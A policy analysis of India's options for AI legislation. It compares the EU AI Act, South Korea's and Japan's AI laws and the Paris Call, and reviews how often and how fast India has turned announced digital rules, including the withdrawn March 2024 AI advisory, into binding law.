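The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts an AI system on the European market, wherever the company is. A tool that ranks job applicants is "high-risk" under the Act, so a firm in Pune that sells one to German employers will have to manage its risks, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation, design the tool so that it keeps logs and a person can oversee it, and appoint a representative in the EU. Fines for breaking these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, with lower limits for small companies.

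The Act also covers companies that never sell software in Europe if Europeans use their system's output there. An outsourcing firm in Hyderabad might run the ranking tool on its own computers and email a shortlist to the German employer. The Act applies to the firm because the employer uses the shortlist in Germany. India's technology industry does a lot of work for foreign clients, and India cannot exempt these firms from the Act by keeping its own rules light.

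Supporters of a law can argue that exporters will have to comply with foreign AI rules anyway, so similar rules at home would cost them little. Exporters might even welcome such rules, because competitors that sell only in India would have to comply too. The argument works for large outsourcing companies such as Infosys, but not for a start-up in Indore with no European customers, for which the whole cost would be new.

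Copying the EU's AI Act would not give Indian companies easier access to Europe either, because they would still have to comply with the EU's own Act. The EU can recognise testing bodies in countries with which it has a suitable agreement, but the digital trade chapter does not provide for this. The omission matters less for developers of hiring and credit tools, because the Act lets them check their own compliance.

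India also has reasons not to copy the Act's details. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not mention caste. Duties for high-risk uses were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the duties for uses such as hiring and credit until as late as December 2027, partly because the technical standards were not ready. India would do better to accept the documents a company has prepared for Europe and ask only for what they lack, such as tests in Indian languages.

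India cannot rely on the Act to protect its own people from biased or unsafe products. The company in Lisbon could sell the bank in Lucknow a version it does not offer in Europe, which would not have to meet the European requirements. General-purpose models are different because developers usually release the same model worldwide. The Act makes developers of the most capable models test for severe risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents to European authorities. If the tests lead a developer to fix a dangerous model, Indians benefit too, but India has no right to see the results.

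### South Korea's binding law and Japan's softer one

South Korea's parliament passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users when a service uses generative AI and label the output. Companies that provide AI for "high-impact" purposes, such as medical care, hiring and loans, must manage the risks, be able to explain results as far as technically possible, and arrange human oversight. Large foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a local representative.

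South Korea's law also covers frontier models. If a model was trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and meets some other conditions, its developer must identify and reduce its risks throughout its life and have a system for responding to accidents. Korean officials said when the law took effect that no existing model met all the conditions. The same Act has rules on synthetic content and high-risk uses, but it does not require approval before release.

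South Korea made the penalties in its AI law very light. The highest fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The law is binding, but it would do little to stop a developer as large as Google that was determined to ignore it.

In May 2025, Japan passed an AI law much closer to India's current approach. The law set up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and requires the government to draw up a national AI plan. Companies must try to use AI responsibly and cooperate with government policy. If AI harms people's rights, the government can investigate and give the company guidance. The law contains no fines, and existing laws deal with crimes and injuries.

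If Vaishnaw's bill followed Japan's example, India would have an AI law but hardly any new enforceable duties for developers. The law could still give the IndiaAI Safety Institute a legal basis and oblige the government to study serious incidents. But it would leave the competing medical chatbots in much the same position as voluntary guidelines do, because the careless company could ignore the advice it received.

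The American government has given little public sign of objecting to either law. In a joint fact sheet in November 2025, South Korea promised that its digital rules would not discriminate against American companies. The two governments named network usage fees and online platform regulation, but not AI. President Trump threatened South Korea with higher tariffs four days after its AI law took effect, but he blamed its parliament's delay in approving the trade deal. American industry groups did criticise the AI law, including its broad definition of high-impact uses.

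South Korea and Japan were also among the first members of Pax Silica. South Korea's AI law took effect the month after the group was founded, and the country remained a member. This is good evidence that India could pass a modest AI law without having to leave the group.

South Korea's AI law is weaker evidence of how the United States would respond to a strict law. The Trump administration may have tolerated it because the fines were tiny and the duties for frontier AI did not yet apply to anyone. South Korea also has more to bargain with than India, since it makes most of the world's advanced memory chips and has promised to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in the United States. And it has large AI developers, such as Naver and LG, which makes it harder to describe the law as aimed at American companies.

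### International declarations

The international declarations that bear on India's choice create no legal duties. In the declaration from India's February 2026 summit, almost 90 countries and organisations endorsed voluntary measures and cooperation. In October, Vaishnaw proposed that countries agree on principles for evaluating AI, but the other governments have not accepted his proposal.

India wants the United Nations to host these discussions. In July its junior foreign minister, Kirti Vardhan Singh, told the UN's first global dialogue on AI governance that India supports human oversight and wants poorer countries to have the capacity to take part, according to Prokerala's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026). In September the foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended every country's right to develop its own AI models, according to Prokerala's *India backs sovereign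 AI models at UN* (2026). India's position on global governance therefore differs from Washington's.

On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. India would have no new obligations unless governments negotiated a treaty and India ratified it. American opposition makes a strong treaty unlikely within a year. The call may still give MeitY another reason to wait, since officials could say they want to see the global framework first.

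The Paris Call, which France launched on 9 November, is the most relevant declaration for a frontier law. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first six governments to sign, and India is not among them. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, which had joined by the next day, but not India. The call remained open to new endorsements, so India could join later.

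The signatories of the Paris Call promised to work on a common way to evaluate frontier models, publish findings that are not sensitive, and share information about serious incidents. Developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also promised to build in ways to shut down their models. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the call has no means of enforcement. The text supports that criticism, because it sets no deadlines or penalties and requires developers to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

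India could use published test results without signing. It would find it harder to use the text's most demanding promise, strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". Indian officials could cite that promise to OpenAI and Anthropic if the companies resisted an Indian testing rule, but India currently has no authority that sets safety standards for frontier models, so the companies have nothing to comply with.

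## How often India turns announced digital rules into binding ones

India would probably need a new Act to give an authority the power to set safety standards for frontier models. It has planned at least six major digital Acts since 2017. Parliament has passed three, and the other three stalled before reaching it. MeitY has a better record with rules under the IT Act, but it has tried only once to make companies seek approval for AI models, and that requirement, issued in March 2024, lasted 14 days.

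In the table, a dash means that the measure had not reached that stage when last reported.

| Measure | Announced | Public draft | Adopted | In force | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection Act | July 2017 | July 2018 | August 2023 | In stages, November 2025 to May 2027 | Main duties not yet binding |
| Telecommunications Act | July 2022 | September 2022 | December 2023 | In stages from June 2024 | Binding |
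| Online Gaming Act | August 2025 | None | August 2025 | Detailed rules still in draft in early 2026 | Bans online money games |
| Digital India Act | March 2023 | Outline only | – | – | Still being drafted, according to a March 2026 report |
| Broadcasting Bill | November 2023 | November 2023 | – | – | Work reportedly suspended in 2024 |
| Digital Competition Bill | February 2023 | March 2024 | – | – | Draft withdrawn by August 2025 |
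| IT Rules | July 2018 | December 2018 | February 2021 | February 2021 | Binding, but under challenge in court |
| IT Rules amendments on gaming and false news | January 2023 | January 2023 | April 2023 | April 2023 | Court struck down the part on false news |
| IT Rules amendments on synthetic content | November 2023 | October 2025 | February 2026 | February 2026 | Binding |
| Advisory on AI models | March 2024 | None | March 2024 | Never binding | Replaced after 14 days |

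### The data protection law

In July 2017 the government asked a retired Supreme Court judge, B.N. Srikrishna, to chair an expert committee on data protection. The committee published a draft bill a year later. The government introduced its own version only in December 2019, after a general election, and Parliament sent that bill to a joint committee. The joint committee took two years and proposed 81 amendments. In August 2022 Vaishnaw, who was already IT minister, withdrew the bill. Both houses passed a much shorter one in August 2023, within a week of its introduction.

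The Act then had little practical effect for more than two years because the government had not finished the rules. MeitY notified them in November 2025 and gave companies 18 months to prepare for the main duties. Those duties and the penalties begin on 13 May 2027, according to *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor* (Rijo, 2026). By then, eight years and nine months will have passed since the first expert draft. Parliament approved the Act five years after that draft, and the rules followed 27 months later.

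The body meant to enforce the Act is also late. On 13 November 2026 India began registering "consent managers", companies through which people can give, review and withdraw consent to the use of their data. Krishnan launched a website for applications, according to the government's e-governance agency, NeGD (2026). The applications go to the Data Protection Board, but Rijo reported two days later that the government had not named any members. At the end of the month, Verma (2026) was still asking in *DPDP Dilemma* whether the Board was ready. An AI Act that created a new regulator could run into the same problem, so the date Parliament passed it would be a poor guide to when anyone could enforce it.

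### Why rules are usually faster than Acts

MeitY took 26 months to turn its draft IT Rules into the final version of February 2021. The 2023 amendments took only three months, and those on synthetic content took less than four. The time taken to pass Acts varies even more. Parliament passed the Online Gaming Act in two days in August 2025, without a public draft, while the Telecommunications Act took 15 months from its first draft and the data protection Act took five years.

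Rules and Acts differ more consistently in how soon they take effect after adoption. The IT Rules took effect on the day MeitY notified them, although large platforms had three months to meet some duties. The synthetic-content amendments took effect after ten days. An Act usually takes effect only after the government writes rules under it and chooses a starting date. The first sections of the Telecommunications Act came into force after six months, and the main duties of the data protection Act will take 45 months. Even the Online Gaming Act, which Parliament passed quickly, still lacked its detailed rules in early 2026, according to Nishith Desai Associates.

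Counting from the first draft understates how long MeitY took to regulate deepfakes. In November 2023 Vaishnaw met the large platforms and promised new regulations on deepfakes within weeks. MeitY published its draft 23 months later. Labelling and takedown duties for AI-generated content therefore became binding 27 months after the minister's promise, even though they needed no vote in Parliament. The four months from draft to binding rules show how fast MeitY can act once it knows what it wants, but it may not yet know what it wants in its AI law.

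Ministers have also missed a deadline on AI regulation. Commentators expected a draft in July 2024, according to *India's MeitY advisory on AI sparks industry debate* (AI Spectrum India). The government instead published a committee's draft report in January 2025 and the voluntary *Guidelines* in November 2025.

Rules are also easier than Acts to challenge in court. The 2023 amendments let the government identify false information about its own work through an official fact-checking unit. The Bombay High Court struck down that power on 20 September 2024, according to Chambers' *Investing in AI in India (Part 3)*. The same amendments set up a system of self-regulation for online games, but it never operated because MeitY did not approve the industry bodies meant to run it. In 2025 Parliament banned online money games.

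### The March 2024 advisory

The advisory on AI models came a few weeks before a general election and shortly after Google's Gemini chatbot had angered a minister with an answer about Modi. MeitY's *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), a letter of 1 March to "all intermediaries / platforms", said that companies could offer "under-testing / unreliable" AI models to Indian users only with the "explicit permission of the Government of India". It also told them to label the output as possibly unreliable and suggested a pop-up notice through which users would accept this.

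The rest of the letter said companies had to prevent their AI systems from spreading unlawful content, discriminating or threatening the integrity of elections. If a tool could produce a deepfake or misinformation, its output should carry permanent metadata identifying the tool and the person who made the item. MeitY wanted companies to comply immediately and report back within 15 days, and it warned that breaking the IT Act or the IT Rules could lead to prosecution.

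The letter cited no legal power to require permission. Sinha's *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory* (2024) points out that an advisory can only explain existing duties. Tripathy's *Analysis* (2024) says the permission requirement was arguably an overreach, since the IT Act does not provide for licensing AI. According to the law firm JSA's *MeitY’s advisory on deployment of AI models*, both ministers responsible, Vaishnaw and his deputy Rajeev Chandrasekhar, confirmed that the advisory was not binding.

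A company still could not safely ignore the whole letter. Tripathy explained that much of it restated duties in the IT Rules, which MeitY could enforce. A month earlier, the government had told the upper house that platforms would break the IT Rules if they neglected the due diligence described in its previous advisory (Rajya Sabha, 2024). Chandrasekhar also presented the new letter as a preview of binding law. He said it was "signalling that this is the future of regulation", according to a TechCrunch report reproduced in Slashdot's *India Reverses AI Stance, Requires Government Approval For Model Launches*.

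The ministers then narrowed the advisory in public without changing its text. On 4 March Chandrasekhar posted that only large platforms needed permission and that start-ups were exempt. He called the process an "insurance policy" against lawsuits from consumers. The Wire (2024) reported that Vaishnaw said the advisory would not apply to platforms in health care or farming and was not a "regulatory framework". Sinha asked which law let the government protect a company from liability by granting it permission, and why start-ups should be denied that protection if it existed. This was a good objection, because an official's approval normally gives no immunity unless a law provides for it.

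Many of the objections came from entrepreneurs. Aravind Srinivas, head of the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a "bad move by India". Pratik Desai, founder of the farming assistant Kissan AI, found it demotivating, according to Inc42's *IT Ministry Removes Approval Need For New AI Models Rollout* (2024). By the ministers' account, Desai's company was exempt both as a start-up and as a farming service, but the letter contained neither exemption. Martin Casado, a partner at the American investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, also criticised the advisory, according to Kowatek's *India drops plan to require approval for AI model launches*. None of these accounts mentions pressure from the American government.

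The practical objections were at least as strong as the legal ones. MeitY did not define an "unreliable" model, and every large language model makes mistakes, so the requirement could have covered all of them. Tripathy noted that India had no testing standard, certificate or recognised laboratory that a company could use to show its model was reliable. MeitY also had not said what an application should contain or how officials would decide on it.

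On 15 March MeitY replaced the letter with a version that dropped the permission requirement and the report to the ministry, but kept the labels, the metadata and the instructions on bias and elections. Inc42 lists eight recipients, all large platforms, including Facebook, YouTube and the Indian social network ShareChat. Two Indian developers of language models, Sarvam AI and Krutrim, did not receive it.

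Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, saw the reversal as a sign of the government's agility. Before the reversal, Sinha had compared the advisory to a draft encryption policy that the government published in 2015 and withdrew within a month.

MeitY later made the labels binding. It has not formally proposed approval for AI models again, although Nadkarni describes a related dispute in July 2026. The ministry had sent notices to WhatsApp about a new username feature, which it feared would help fraudsters. Observers asked whether it was threatening companies with the loss of safe harbour so that it could approve products before launch. MeitY may therefore be able to delay some intermediaries' products informally.

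### How much the record can support

Parliament passed three of the six planned Acts, but that 50% rate is a poor estimate of an AI law's chances. Even if the six were a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from 12% to 88%. The sample is not random because it contains only prominent measures that attracted press coverage. Ministries may have abandoned other plans before anyone outside noticed, which would make the real rate lower.

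The rules are an even more selective sample because all three were adopted. MeitY has other drafts that it has not finished, such as its March 2026 proposal to make advisories binding on intermediaries, which was still pending in August.

The three failed or unfinished Acts all stalled while the government was still drafting them or reconsidering its draft, and none lost a vote. Two of them had met strong opposition from companies or online creators. The Broadcasting Bill is typical. According to a Nishith Desai Associates report, a minister told Parliament in December 2025 that the government had examined the comments on its 2023 draft, but did not say whether there would be another draft.

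The government did not publish a draft of the Digital India Act. In early 2023 it was developing the bill to tackle online crime, according to Editorji's *Indian Government to introduce Digital India Act to tackle online crime*. That March, Chandrasekhar presented an outline that included the question of whether all intermediaries should keep their safe harbour. In December 2023 he said the bill was unlikely to pass before the 2024 election because it needed more discussion. The bill lost its main advocate when he left the government after losing his race in that election.

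An AI law has some of the same weaknesses. It covers a broad subject, many companies have an interest in its details, and the ministry has not published even an outline. Vaishnaw supports it and has more influence than Chandrasekhar did because he sits in the cabinet, but he also ran MeitY when the Digital India Act stalled.

### The steps after the consultation paper

Once MeitY publishes its paper, it will collect comments and decide what kind of law it wants. Under a 2014 government policy, a ministry should then publish a draft bill for at least 30 days, although ministries often ignore this. Deadlines for comments also tend to slip. The telecoms department moved quickly in 2022, publishing a draft bill two months after its consultation paper.

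MeitY would next have to settle the text with other ministries. The finance ministry has argued against a single AI law, the home ministry wants enforceable standards, and the commerce ministry is negotiating with Washington. The law ministry checks the drafting, and the cabinet approves the bill. An AI bill is most likely to stall at this stage, which outsiders would see very little of.

A minister can introduce the bill in either house. Parliament can then choose whether to send it to a committee. A committee can improve a technical bill by hearing from people the ministry did not consult, but this takes time. The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology took almost 15 months from its first hearing to its report, *Impact of emergence of Artificial Technology and related issues*, and it did not have to agree on the text of a law. Parliament sent neither the Telecommunications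 Act nor the final data protection bill to a committee.

Both houses must pass the same text by a simple majority, and the president then signs it. This is normally quick for a bill the government wants. The government then has to write the rules, appoint any new regulator and bring the Act into force. If the Act left the definition of a frontier model or the testing standards to the rules, developers would not know their main duties until those rules were finished.

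### The calendar and the 2029 election

Parliament usually meets for a budget session from late January to early April, a monsoon session in July and August, and a winter session in December. The next general election is due in spring 2029. If the consultation paper came out in January 2027, the government would have six ordinary sessions to pass a law, plus a short one just before the election that would deal mainly with an interim budget.

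The Telecommunications Act is the best precedent for the timing because it also began with a consultation paper. It became law 17 months after that paper, and its first sections took effect 23 months after it. At that pace, a paper in January 2027 would lead to an AI Act in the monsoon session of 2028, with the first duties starting around the end of that year. If MeitY instead published a draft bill in March 2027 and it moved as slowly as the data protection law, Parliament would pass it in 2032 and the main duties would begin around the end of 2035.

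A bill pending in the lower house lapses when that house dissolves for an election. If the government introduced an AI bill there in late 2027 and a committee spent two years on it, as happened with data protection, the next government would have to start again. A bill introduced in the upper house and still pending there would survive, though a new minister might not want it.

Elections can also speed up legislation. Parliament passed the data protection act in August 2023 and the Telecommunications Act that December, both in the nine months before the 2024 election. In 2028, the government might want to show voters that it has acted on deepfakes and children's safety. Testing duties for frontier developers would be less useful in a campaign, so ministers could drop them to get the rest of the bill through.

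Passing an Act takes longer than issuing rules, so it also gives other governments more time to object. If an AI Act moved at the pace of the Telecommunications Act, American companies and trade officials would have about 15 months between the first draft and the final vote to press for changes. They had less than four months to do so on the synthetic-content rules.

Judging by this record, an AI Act before the 2029 election is somewhat less likely than not. The government can pass a bill in days, but it has missed the deadline for the consultation paper. New binding rules on AI content by the end of 2027 are much more likely, because MeitY can amend the IT Rules without Parliament and already has drafts to finish.
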